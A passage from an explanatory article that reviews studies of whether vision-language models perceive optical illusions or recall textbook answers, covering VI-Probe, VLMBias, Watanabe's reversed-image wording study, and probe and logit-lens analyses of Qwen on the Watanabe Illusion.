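The researchers also removed the targets and kept the inducers. For example, they showed the rings of outer circles from the Ebbinghaus figure without the two central circles, and asked whether the central circles were the same size. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini always answered as if the central circles were there and equal. The two Gemini models did this for 18% of the Ebbinghaus pictures, and no Claude or Qwen model did it for any of them.

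In the Müller-Lyer version, all the OpenAI and Google models gave the usual answer every time. This is weaker evidence, because the fins still mark where the missing lines would end. The gaps between the fins are equal, so a model could reasonably have judged those instead. The Ebbinghaus rings leave no such substitute for the circles, but the question assumes there are two circles and allows only yes or no, which pushes a model towards an answer.

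In VI-Probe, models also write out their reasoning, but a model can describe a comparison it hasn't made. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this on mathematical and other reasoning problems by swapping the image before models wrote that they were examining it again. Models from three families mostly missed the swap.

The effect of drawing guide lines on the figures also suggests recall. On the size illusions, alignment marks or measuring grids improved accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models but reduced accuracy on the altered images for 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, fell from 41.1% to 23.2% on the altered images. Such marks should make a real difference easier to see, but they also resemble the lines often added in explanations of illusions to prove that the targets are equal, which may be why they made "same" a more likely answer.

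### Missing a difference without any illusion

Sun and colleagues propose other causes for Claude Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models. Opus lost 40.4 points with the inducers and 39.8 without them, which gives an R of 1.01. They interpret this as competition between perception and memory. All the Qwen models had an R below 1, which the researchers attribute to limited visual processing.

Qwen3-VL-32B was right about only 24.2% of the unequal controls, and adding the inducers reduced this by just 8.6 points. It already misses most differences between plain targets, so it could miss them in a famous figure without remembering the figure.

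However, R alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A model that always answered "same" would score 100% on both kinds of equal picture and 0% on both kinds of unequal one, so its R would be about 1, like Opus's. At the other extreme, the paper attributes Qwen2.5-VL-3B's R of 0.13 to "nearly identical" losses on illusions and controls, but the published accuracies show losses of 8.3 and 63.8 points. The model lost little accuracy on illusions because it was already wrong about most of the originals.

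The four accuracies are more informative than their ratio. For Opus, the inducers lowered accuracy by 21.6 points when the targets were unequal and by 21.0 points when they were equal. Recall of "same" can explain the first loss but not the second, because "same" is the correct answer when the targets are equal. Something else about the inducers must have affected Opus, which supports mixed causes. GPT-5 lost only 4.8 points on the equal targets.

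The difficulty with plain differences may also depend on the question and the model. When control images contained a real 10% difference, the two Claude models that Watanabe tested later chose the larger side in 77 to 100% of calls. He asked them to pick a side, which is easier than deciding whether the sides differ.

### Models that called equal targets different

Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on altered images than on originals. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on the picture more than on memory, and they make a similar argument about GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. The results for the size illusions suggest that these models don't all belong together:

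| Model | Original | Altered image | Equal control | Unequal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.5% | 72.3% | 90.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 66.9% | 94.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.0% | 66.0% | 25.6% | 81.7% |

The targets are equal in both the originals and the equal controls. Haiku was right about 90.9% of the controls but only 26.5% of the originals, so the inducers must have changed its answers. The gap was even larger for GPT-4o-mini. This resembles the second row of the earlier table, in which a model sees the illusion as people do. Zhang and colleagues counted this pattern as humanlike in GVIL. GPT-5-nano was wrong about most of the equal controls too, so it probably tended to answer "different" in general.

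Haiku and GPT-4o-mini may therefore be looking at the picture and being fooled by it. The test can't confirm a human-like illusion, because the models were never asked which target was larger. The inducers may have confused them without making them misjudge the sizes in the same direction as people. A model could also be recalling that people see the two circles as different. An altered image can't rule this out, but a reversed image can help to test it.

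GPT-5 showed a similar pattern when the researchers changed its instructions. They told it to ignore prior knowledge and typical patterns and to judge only from "direct visual perception". On the size illusions, its accuracy then changed as follows:

- originals, from 98.4% to 14.1%
- altered images, from 2.0% to 66.0%
- equal controls, 100% both times
- unequal controls, from 59.9% to 65.4%

Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from memory to visual analysis, and that it could detect the differences all along. With the new instruction, it detected real differences about as well inside the figures as outside them. But if it was comparing the targets accurately, it should have judged the targets in the original figures equal, as it did for every control with equal targets.

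The results fit at least three explanations. GPT-5 may encode the figures with a human-like bias that its remembered answer normally hides. The words "visual perception" may have turned a question about physical properties into one about appearance, for which "different" is the right answer. Or GPT-5 may have recognised the figure and taken the warning about typical patterns as a hint that the typical answer was wrong. The first would be an important finding about vision, while the other two concern how the model interprets instructions.

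### Less evidence for brightness and colour

In five of VI-Probe's seven brightness and colour illusions, the model has to compare the colours of two targets. These five are simultaneous contrast, the Chubb illusion, two Cornsweet figures and a version of White's effect. The other two show Mach bands, the light or dark strips that people see along the edges between areas of different brightness. For these, the question is whether there is a boundary between neighbouring regions.

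Sun and colleagues compare the categories by subtracting accuracy on the altered images from accuracy on the unequal controls. A larger gap means the inducers did more to stop a model from noticing a real difference. The two approximate values below are calculated from each family's overall gap, which is the average of its three category gaps. For OpenAI's colour figures, this gives 3 × 28.2 − 33.1 − 31.2 = 20.3.

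| Model family | Length | Orientation | Brightness and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.1 | 31.2 | about 20 |
| Google | 18.5 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | 25.8 | about 19 | 2.1 |
| Qwen | 1.1 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

For every family except Qwen, the gap was smallest for brightness and colour. The models may rely less on recall for these figures. They may also miss many colour differences in the controls, which would leave little accuracy for the inducers to remove. The gap is the same whether a model scores 90% and 88% or 12% and 10%, so the gap alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

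A category average can also hide large differences between figures. Qwen3-VL-235B was right about 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer images and none of the altered Ebbinghaus images, although both are size illusions. Sun and colleagues report separate results for those two figures but not for simultaneous contrast.

The argument from recall is therefore strongest for illusions of lines and circles. For colour, the most direct evidence is still one example from Mao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o was right about the checker-shadow figure but not about their picture of a skier.

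### Did the models know the usual answers?

VI-Probe infers recall from a model's errors, whereas *Vision Language Models are Biased* first tested whether models already knew the illusions. Its benchmark, VLMBias, includes six geometric illusions, among them the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures, but no colour illusions. The researchers asked five models from 2025 to name each illusion and state the question people usually ask about it and the correct answer. All five models did this without error.

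They then asked physical questions about original and altered versions of the same figures:

| Model | Original | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 5.1% |
| o3 | 91.7% | 9.1% |
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| Average | 78.0% | 23.7% |

Four of the models mostly gave the usual answer even when it was no longer true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also state that answer, but when it was correct, the model gave it less than half the time. The results don't include unequal targets without inducers, so they can't show how many of the other models' errors came from poor vision rather than recall.

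The rest of VLMBias applies the same idea to familiar things such as animals with an extra leg, altered flags and logos with an extra stripe. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.05%. When the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture, such as "Ebbinghaus illusion", accuracy fell to 12.56%. The name has no bearing on whether the circles differ, so the drop is consistent with the name helping a model retrieve the usual answer. Removing or changing the background, which leaves less of the familiar subject to recognise, raised accuracy to 38.14%.

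To find where the information gets lost, the researchers fitted probes to a small open VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, using images of animals with four or five legs. Probes distinguished the two with 95.26% accuracy from the vision encoder's output and 89.08% accuracy from the language model's last layer. Yet the full model was right only 49.71% of the time, about the same as guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

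Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model also had trouble counting plain rectangles, which have no usual number to recall. It was right 65.52% of the time when there were four or five rectangles, while a probe on its encoder reached 99.42%, so the model must also have some general difficulty using what its encoder detects. The result may not apply to colour illusions, because an encoder that preserves an extra leg could still lose a small difference between two greys.

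### Scores from 2026

All the models in these tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, now have newer replacements, and scores on VLMBias have risen a great deal. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whereas the best of the five earlier models scored 20.25%. The new score covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on the illusions.

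Lan and colleagues also built a harder test of whether models answer from the picture when it conflicts with what is usual. It includes chairs with five legs and mugs with fur, as well as questions that can't be answered from the picture, such as what is inside a closed box. Six models from 2026 scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered incorrectly, but the other five models, which weren't used to choose the questions, also scored in this range. Newer models can still answer according to what is usual instead of what the picture shows, although none of these pictures is an optical illusion.

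## How it looks and what it is: one question asked eight ways

VI-Probe couldn't show whether the inducers fooled a model in the same direction as they fool people. In November 2026 Eiji Watanabe, who had led the PredNet experiment with the rotating snakes, published a study that tests this. He reversed the inducers in his figures and asked the same question about each picture in eight ways, from one that misleads the model to one that gives away the truth.

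### Three hundred new drawings

Watanabe used a program to draw 25 classical illusions. Eleven are geometric, five concern lightness, three concern colour, and the rest involve illusory shapes, apparent motion or depth. Each illusion has a normal, a reversed and a control version. Each version has four drawings, which vary in colour, size, line width and position, so there are 300 images in total.

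For 13 of the illusions, the model picks a side, such as the lighter of two squares. Reversing the inducers, for example by swapping the dark and light backgrounds in simultaneous contrast, moves the illusion to the other side. For the other 12, the model answers yes or no, for instance to whether some lines look parallel. Their reversed images show another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. For 11 illusions, two of the four control images contain a real difference of 10%, such as one grey being lighter than the other.

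The table shows the eight wordings for a Müller-Lyer figure in which people see the top line as longer.

| Wording | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| False fact | The bottom line is slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | The same question, with advice not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical question | Which line is actually longer? |
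| Illusion | The same question as in the neutral wording, after a statement that this is an illusion |
| Kind | The same, after a statement that this is an illusion of length |
| Name | The same, after the name of the illusion |
| Truth | The lines are equally long. Even so, which looks longer? |

Seven of the eight questions are therefore about appearance. Each prompt ended with the permitted answers, such as "top", "bottom" and "same", and the model had to reply with one word.

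The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (text in which a model reasons before it answers) on and off. When allowed to think, Haiku did so in 99% of its calls and Sonnet in 31%. With three paraphrases of each wording and 16 repetitions, each of the four settings produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers, or 460,800 in total. That total makes the study look bigger than it is, because the 384 answers about any one illusion, for a given wording and setting, concern only eight pictures, four normal and four reversed.

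### Models have favourite positions

If a model tends to say "left" and the left-hand square is on the dark background, the model will seem susceptible to simultaneous contrast even if its answer doesn't depend on the greys.

Such preferences can be very strong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed seven VLMs the checker-shadow figure 50 times and told them to pick one of its two marked squares at random. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the same square every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also never varied its choice when instructed in English, but it split almost evenly between the squares when instructed in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 chose one square about 35 times out of 50, even though it sometimes added that this was a well-known illusion and that the squares had the same colour.

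Zheng and colleagues think a perceptual bias influenced Doubao's choices despite its correct knowledge. The test can't establish this, because nobody asked the model about lightness and the two squares differ in position as well as in apparent shade. The researchers acknowledge the position problem and suggest using rotated or mirrored copies. Claude's results are also hard to explain by shading alone, since the picture was the same in both languages.

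The same models also favoured certain positions in pictures with no illusion. In a three-by-three grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same cell in 49 of 50 English trials, and several models kept choosing the same slip from a set of identical paper slips. Models also favour certain positions when a question has a right answer. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), models had to find a 2 among 5s. GPT-4o named the top-right corner 47.9% of the time in the hardest version, and Claude Sonnet named the bottom-left quarter more than half the time in the two harder versions.

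Watanabe's direction measure, D, cancels a preference of this kind. It leaves out the "same" answers and gives the share of the rest that name the side people would choose:

D = illusion side / (illusion side + other side)

A test might use 100 normal images in which people see the left square as lighter, and 100 reversed images in which they see the right one as lighter.

- A model that always says "left" names the illusion side on all the normal images and none of the reversed ones, so D = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.
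- A model that always picks the square on the dark background gets D = 200 / (200 + 0) = 1.
- A model that follows the backgrounds but leans to the left might name the illusion side on all 100 normal images and on 60 reversed ones, so D = 160 / (160 + 40) = 0.8.

A value well below 0.5 means the answers consistently go against human perception. Since D excludes "same" answers, it can reach 1 even when a model names a side in only a handful of answers. Watanabe therefore calls an effect stimulus-driven only if at least 10% of the answers name a side and the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies above 0.5.

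The yes/no figures need a different measure, so Watanabe subtracts the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the normal and reversed images. If a model classifies a pattern as moving in 98% of the illusions and 98% of the controls, the difference is zero, and the model gets no credit for recognising the general shape of a famous figure.

### The physical question and the stated truth

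| Setting | Illusion answers, physical question | Illusion answers, truth stated | D, neutral | D, truth stated | Stimulus-driven, truth stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

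(The two values of D for Sonnet without thinking are averages of the published values for single illusions.)

The physical question nearly eliminated illusion answers. Even when the prompt stated that the targets were equal, most of the models' answers about appearance were still the ones people give. Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was or what it was called didn't help either.

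Haiku without thinking shows why the share of illusion answers is a poor measure by itself. It gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after reading the truth, but when it named a side, its choice followed the inducers barely more often than chance. The yes/no figures must have raised its total. For Sonnet with thinking, 85% of the side answers named the illusion side (95% confidence interval 74 to 96%).

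Results also differed widely between illusions, which the average doesn't show. Sonnet's side answers always followed the inducers for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, with or without thinking. For the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, its D was about 0.5. The Ponzo illusion is also a standard textbook example, so fame alone doesn't predict which figures will produce a human-like answer.

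Two of the wordings are harder to compare with the neutral question. "Even so, which line looks longer?" implies that one of them does, which discourages the answer "same". Watanabe acknowledges this, and D shows where the side answers went, but the phrase probably contributed to the high percentages in the third column.

The warning is the other complication, because it was the only wording about appearance that reduced illusion answers, most strongly with thinking on. Telling people to be careful doesn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal to them, so the warning may well have changed how the models interpreted Watanabe's question.

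The false statements given to the models always favoured the side opposite the illusion. When the models named a side, they still mostly chose the illusion side, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. To see how the models treated false statements in general, Watanabe paired them with control images and chose the false side at random. Sonnet named the side in the statement 84% of the time, so the illusion images seem able to override a claim that Sonnet would otherwise accept.

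The same result means much less for Haiku without thinking. On the control images, 69% of its side answers named the side that the statement had *not* mentioned, apparently because it took "even so" to signal a contrast between fact and appearance. On the illusion images, the unmentioned side was always the illusion side, so this reading would raise D well above 0.5 without any influence from the picture.

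### Brightness and colour

The next table gives D for four of the brightness and colour illusions, first for the neutral question and then after the stated truth. The last row shows how often the models found a real 10% difference in the control images, averaged over the four settings.

| Setting | Simultaneous contrast | Checker shadow | Colour contrast | White's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 0.94, 0.79 | 0.48, 0.53 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.42 |
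| Haiku, thinking on | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.93, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.65 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.59 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Real difference found | 96% | 100% | not tested | 82% |

Simultaneous contrast is the only one of the four in which D was well above 0.5 in every setting. When Sonnet named a square, it almost always named the one on the dark background, and its answer switched sides when the backgrounds did. The checker-shadow figure gave the same result in every setting except Haiku without thinking. Memory of one famous picture can't explain these answers, because Watanabe swapped the light and dark surroundings between drawings.

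White's effect was weaker, perhaps partly because the models were also worse at detecting a real difference in its control images. Another possible reason is that White's effect doesn't follow the simple rule that a grey looks lighter next to dark areas, so a model that has learned only this rule could give either answer.

The colour contrast results are the oddest in the study. Haiku's side answers went against human perception almost every time without thinking, but agreed with it every time once thinking was turned on. The pictures were the same, and thinking happens after the vision encoder has finished, so the reversal must have come from a later stage. The encoder's output may already have favoured the human answer, and Haiku needed some reasoning to use it. But Haiku is at least as likely to have used the extra text to work out which patch people usually see as more strongly coloured.

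Sonnet gave the human answer in this figure without thinking. In the setting that allowed thinking, Watanabe also compared Sonnet's calls with and without it, and D was slightly higher with thinking (0.93 against 0.88 for the neutral question). But Sonnet chose when to think, so the pictures in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

### The same answer without the illusion

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control images as well:

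- The Fraser spiral consists of circles that look like a spiral because of the twisted pattern along them. The models called it a spiral even without the twist.
- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings seem to turn as a viewer moves towards them, and the Ouchi pattern seems to shift. The models reported movement after Watanabe had removed the features that cause it.
- The Kanizsa triangle appears between three notched discs. With the notches facing outwards people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90 to 100% of calls.
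- In the control for the rotating snakes, the order of light and dark elements alternates, and the rings look still to people. The models said that they rotated in 92 to 100% of calls.

For the spiral, the rings and the Ouchi pattern, the figure was 94 to 100% in every setting. Sonnet reported the Kanizsa triangle more often in the controls than in the real illusion, possibly because it recognised the real one and answered that no triangle was drawn. These errors resemble the ones Ullman found with his look-alikes. In a preliminary check, the illusion's name and its "typical" answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the reply.

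Only for the snakes did the models also have to name a direction. Haiku named the same direction for the normal and reversed images. Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people see (D = 0.99 for the neutral question, compared with 0.61 without thinking). Watanabe takes this as evidence that Sonnet was responding to the stimulus and not only to the familiar figure.

It was, but that doesn't mean anything in the model resembled motion. Vision researchers have described how the order of light and dark elements determines the direction of the illusory motion, and Sonnet may have learned this rule and applied it to the order in the picture. Most of the motion-estimating networks that Rosario and colleagues tested missed this illusion, so Sonnet's success with a still picture is easier to explain as an inference from a rule.

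### Could the models simply have said "the same"?

Watanabe argues that the models could detect the physical facts, because they answered the physical question about the illusions correctly and found real 10% differences in what he calls the same displays. But the two results come from different pictures and different questions, so together they don't show that a model measured two targets inside an illusion and then, on request, described how they looked.

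The targets were equal in every illusion image, so "same" was always the correct answer to the physical question. They differed only in control images, which had no inducers. Haiku without thinking found those differences 77% of the time and the other settings 99 to 100%, but these scores come from the neutral question about appearance, not the physical one. A model that identified an illusion and answered "same" whenever the question contained the word "actually" would therefore have done as well as one that compared the greys.

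GPT-5 seems to have done something very similar in VI-Probe, even when the targets really differed. Watanabe made no altered images, but he published all the answers, including those to the physical question about the unequal control images. Anyone can therefore check whether that wording makes the Claude models more likely to answer "same" when that is wrong, though this would not show what they do when inducers are present.

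In the control images, the models could usually detect a 10% difference between plain targets, which for a grey of 128 is about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The test did not include smaller differences, and colour contrast had no such check. Accuracy was lower for some figures, such as Shepard's tables, where the models found the real difference 73% of the time.

The answers to the physical question do show that these models treat it differently from a question about appearance. That is useful to someone who wants to know what is in an image, even if it is still unclear where the answer "same" comes from.

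### Human illusions that survive the truth

People go on seeing an illusion after they learn the truth. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after a viewer has measured them with a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) uses this example to illustrate the idea that vision is "encapsulated", meaning it can't draw on everything the viewer knows. Lightness illusions also persist when the viewer knows better because, according to Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception*, the visual system applies its assumptions about light and surfaces by reflex.

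This doesn't prove that knowledge never influences vision. *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding* points out that a single case of influence would show that it can, however many illusions persist. Long practice may also weaken an illusion even when being told about it doesn't. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, experts in reading medical images were less susceptible than other people to the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions, though not to Shepard's tables.

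Watanabe compares the models' persistent illusion answers with this human pattern. But people often get the physical question wrong too, as Shinozaki and colleagues found, because how a figure looks may be the only evidence they have. The Claude models, by contrast, nearly always avoided the illusion answer to that question, although the prompt gave them no hint. They answered like a person who already knows these figures and can say both that the lines are equal and that the top one looks longer.

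Such a person could give the second answer from experience or from a textbook. Watanabe accepts that the same doubt applies to his models. They may have learned how people describe the appearance of these figures, and he writes that his data can't distinguish this from a persistent illusion.

D can't distinguish them either. A program could read every pixel value exactly and also contain the rule "people say that the grey on the darker background looks lighter". It would answer "same" to the physical question and name the illusion side for every appearance question, whether or not someone had told it the truth. Reversing the backgrounds would reverse its appearance answers, so D would be 1. The reversed images rule out a preference for one side or a memorised answer such as "the left one", but not a general rule about dark backgrounds.

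Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may report what they think an experimenter expects. Firestone and Scholl discuss a finding that hills look steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. The effect disappeared when researchers gave volunteers a plausible explanation for the backpack, telling them it held monitoring equipment. The original volunteers had probably guessed the experiment's purpose and adjusted their estimates. Firestone and Scholl recommend asking volunteers afterwards what they thought the study was about, and asking the key question in several ways, some relying more on perception and others more on judgment.

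Watanabe follows the second piece of advice only in part, because seven of the eight wordings are about how the figure looks. A model that has learned what people say about illusions can use that to answer all seven. This would be harder in a task that depends on perception but doesn't require a description.

People's visual judgments also depend on how a question is worded. *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation* describes experiments by Arend and Spehar in which people judged a patch inside a plain surround on a computer screen. They were sometimes told to imagine that the surround changed because its paper was different, and sometimes that the light on both papers had changed. Their judgments of the same simple display differed roughly as they should have under each assumption. People can therefore answer more than one question about a single picture,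 so a model that does the same isn't necessarily reciting.

A better test would vary the strength of the illusion. If the encoder shifts the two greys apart, the shift should shrink as the backgrounds become more alike, and the model should increasingly answer "same" to appearance questions. A model that applies a rule might keep naming the side with the darker background as long as it can tell which is darker. Watanabe's program draws each figure from adjustable values, so other researchers could produce such a series. Another approach is to use an illusion that has no famous description for the model to recall. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) does this with a figure that none of four VLMs could name.

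Watanabe also collected no human judgments. He took each illusion's direction from the research literature, and some of his drawings may have a weaker or different effect on people. He is unsure, for example, which way the reversed version of the vertical-horizontal figure should work. People also vary in their response, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that the Müller-Lyer illusion is weaker in many non-Western groups and that some hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. Both models come from Anthropic, and the results may not carry over to models from OpenAI or Google, which made rather different errors in VI-Probe.

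## An illusion the models could not name

The 25 figures in Watanabe's wording study all appear in the research literature, so the Claude models could have learned how people describe them. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* uses a figure that few people have written about. Watanabe put it online in 2018, and he and four colleagues, including Kitaoka, have since measured its effect on people and VLMs.

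The picture shows a circle in the lower left corner. A short line inside the circle slopes upwards at 23.5° from the horizontal. Eleven evenly spaced dots run down the right edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot, but people usually choose a dot near the middle.

One likely reason is that lines close to horizontal look even closer to horizontal than they are, as Bouma and Andriessen reported in 1968. An error in slope grows with distance. As an illustration, suppose the line starts 450 pixels from the dots and the dots are 24 pixels apart:

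- at 23.5°, the line rises 450 × tan 23.5° = 196 pixels on its way to the dots
- at 20°, it rises 164 pixels and arrives more than one dot too low
- at 12.5°, it rises 100 pixels and arrives four dots too low

People may also make errors when they extend the line in their minds. Psychologists have proposed this explanation for the Poggendorff figure, in which a sloping line passes behind a bar and its two visible parts look misaligned. Spivey Knowlton and Bridgeman (1993) note in *Spatial context affects the Poggendorff illusion* that two aligned sloping segments look misaligned even without the bar, an effect known since the nineteenth century. So although the Watanabe Illusion is obscure, related illusions are well documented.

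### People and models on the same picture

The researchers asked people online which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once counting from the bottom. After exclusions, they had answers from 131 people. They combined each person's two answers into an index:

index = ((number from top − 1) + (11 − number from bottom)) / 2

The correct answers are 1 and 11, which give an index of 0. The fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom, so someone who chooses it in both counts gets an index of (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. The maximum index is 10.

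Five VLMs received the same picture and questions, 60 times each, with every question in a new conversation. The table gives the mean answers. The two numbers should add up to 12 if both refer to the same dot.

| | From top | From bottom | Sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 11.01 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 10.62 | 4.91 |
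| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 9.66 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.27 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 12.08 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 10.52 | 7.78 |

When counting from the top, 6 of the 131 people chose the correct dot, and the models chose it in 2 of 299 answers. The researchers conclude that all five models share the human bias.

To check whether the models knew the figure, the researchers showed it to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and asked them to identify it. None identified it in any of 80 trials. Opus and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures every time, and Gemini did too, except in some of the Müller-Lyer trials.

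This is good evidence that the three commercial models didn't recognise the figure. It is weak evidence about Qwen, because Qwen named the famous figures in only 4 of 60 trials. A better reason to doubt that Qwen remembered the figure is that the only earlier paper to show a version of it, by Usui and Kitaoka, came out after Qwen's release in March 2025.

A model could still have applied what it knew about a similar illusion. In 13 of the 80 trials, the models named another illusion, most often Poggendorff. But knowing the Poggendorff illusion doesn't reliably produce the human answer, since in the wording study Haiku mostly agreed with people about that figure when thinking was off and disagreed when it was on.

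### Why a guess gets an index of 5

The models err in the same direction as people, but this means very little because the correct dot is at the top of the row, so every wrong answer is too low.

The size of the index isn't much better as evidence. Suppose a model ignores the picture and gives the same number, k, whether it counts from the top or the bottom. Then:

index = ((k − 1) + (11 − k)) / 2 = 10 / 2 = 5

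The k cancels out, so the index is 5 whatever number the model favours. A model that always chooses the middle dot also gets 5, and a model that answers at random gets 5 on average. Both Qwen models and Claude Sonnet score within 0.2 of 5.

The models' separate answers also look like the same number repeated. Sonnet averaged about four from both the top and the bottom, but those are different dots, the fourth and the eighth. Both Qwen models answered about five from either end. People were more consistent, with answers corresponding to dot 4.65 when they counted from the top and dot 5.64 from the bottom, both above the middle dot.

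The researchers also point out that people's errors were about one dot larger when they counted from the bottom, and that both Qwen models showed the same asymmetry. However, this difference always equals 12 minus the sum of the two answers, so it is just another measure of inconsistency. A model that answers "five" both times has an asymmetry of two dots, whatever the picture shows.

The answers from Gemini and GPT-5.5 Instant are harder to dismiss because neither model simply repeated a number. Gemini's two answers agree on roughly the seventh dot. GPT-5.5 Instant changed its number a lot with the direction of counting, and its answers correspond to the eighth dot when it counted from the top and to a point between the ninth and tenth when it counted from the bottom. But its index is nearly twice the human one. It may have followed the line at far too flat an angle, or chosen a dot roughly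 level with the circle.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT's image generator to put a star on the dot that the line would hit, and it put the star near the sixth dot. The generator didn't have to give a number, so a habit of saying "five" can't explain this result, but a guess at the middle could. The result also comes from only one picture.

People may also hedge towards the middle. The experiment had no second figure with the correct dot in a different position, so part of the human index of 4.15 could come from caution rather than from how the line looks.

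### What the vision encoder keeps

Qwen2.5-VL-32B is an open model, so the researchers could examine its internal vectors. They first fitted linear probes to its vision encoder. A probe of this kind multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results:

estimated angle = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x values come from the model, and the researchers choose b and the weights to fit pictures whose angles they know. Because the formula is simple, a good estimate suggests that the vector already contains the information in an accessible form.

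The researchers drew 68 new pictures, with 17 line angles in four versions each. They fitted the probe to 67 pictures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture. The probe estimated the angle with an average error of 2.23° from the encoder's output and 2.43° after the connector. Another probe estimated which dot the line pointed to, with an average error of 0.61 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots counting from the top and 5.60 counting from the bottom.

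The test was a little easy, because whenever the researchers held out one picture, three others with the same angle stayed in the training set. Holding out all four would have shown whether the probe can estimate an angle that was not in its training set. But the probe's errors could hardly have been this small if the encoder had lost the slope, so the language model probably received enough information to choose the right dot or one close to it.

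The model may not have used that information. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a probe can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

### Reading the language model's answer early

The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 64 layers. Each layer adds to a vector, and after the last one, a fixed set of weights turns the vector into a score for every possible token. The logit lens applies this final step at an earlier layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there.

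A toy example with two numbers shows how an answer can change between layers. Suppose a vector holds the score for "1" followed by the score for "5". After a middle layer the vector is (2, 1), which gives "1" a probability of 73% and "5" a probability of 27%. If later layers add (−1.5, 1), the vector becomes (0.5, 2), and the probability of "5" rises to 82%.

The researchers saw a change like this in Qwen. They supplied the beginning of its answer and then measured the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 at every layer. They used four different beginnings:

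| Beginning of the answer | Leading digit in the middle layers | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 4% | 29% |
| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 9% | 19% |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 94% | 1% |
| "The number five is the" | 5 | 3% | 86% |

With the first two beginnings, which call for a visual judgment, the correct digit was the most probable between about layers 35 and 45, with a probability of up to 40 to 50%. Its probability then fell, and by the final layer digits around 5 were more probable. The researchers conclude that the model finds the right dot partway through and that its late layers replace it with an answer like the one people give.

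Other work makes a late loss of visual information plausible. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that on tasks that involve dividing a picture into regions, visual information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. In Qwen, which has 64 layers, that drop would start around layer 43, close to where the "1" begins to fade.

### Did the middle layers find the top dot?

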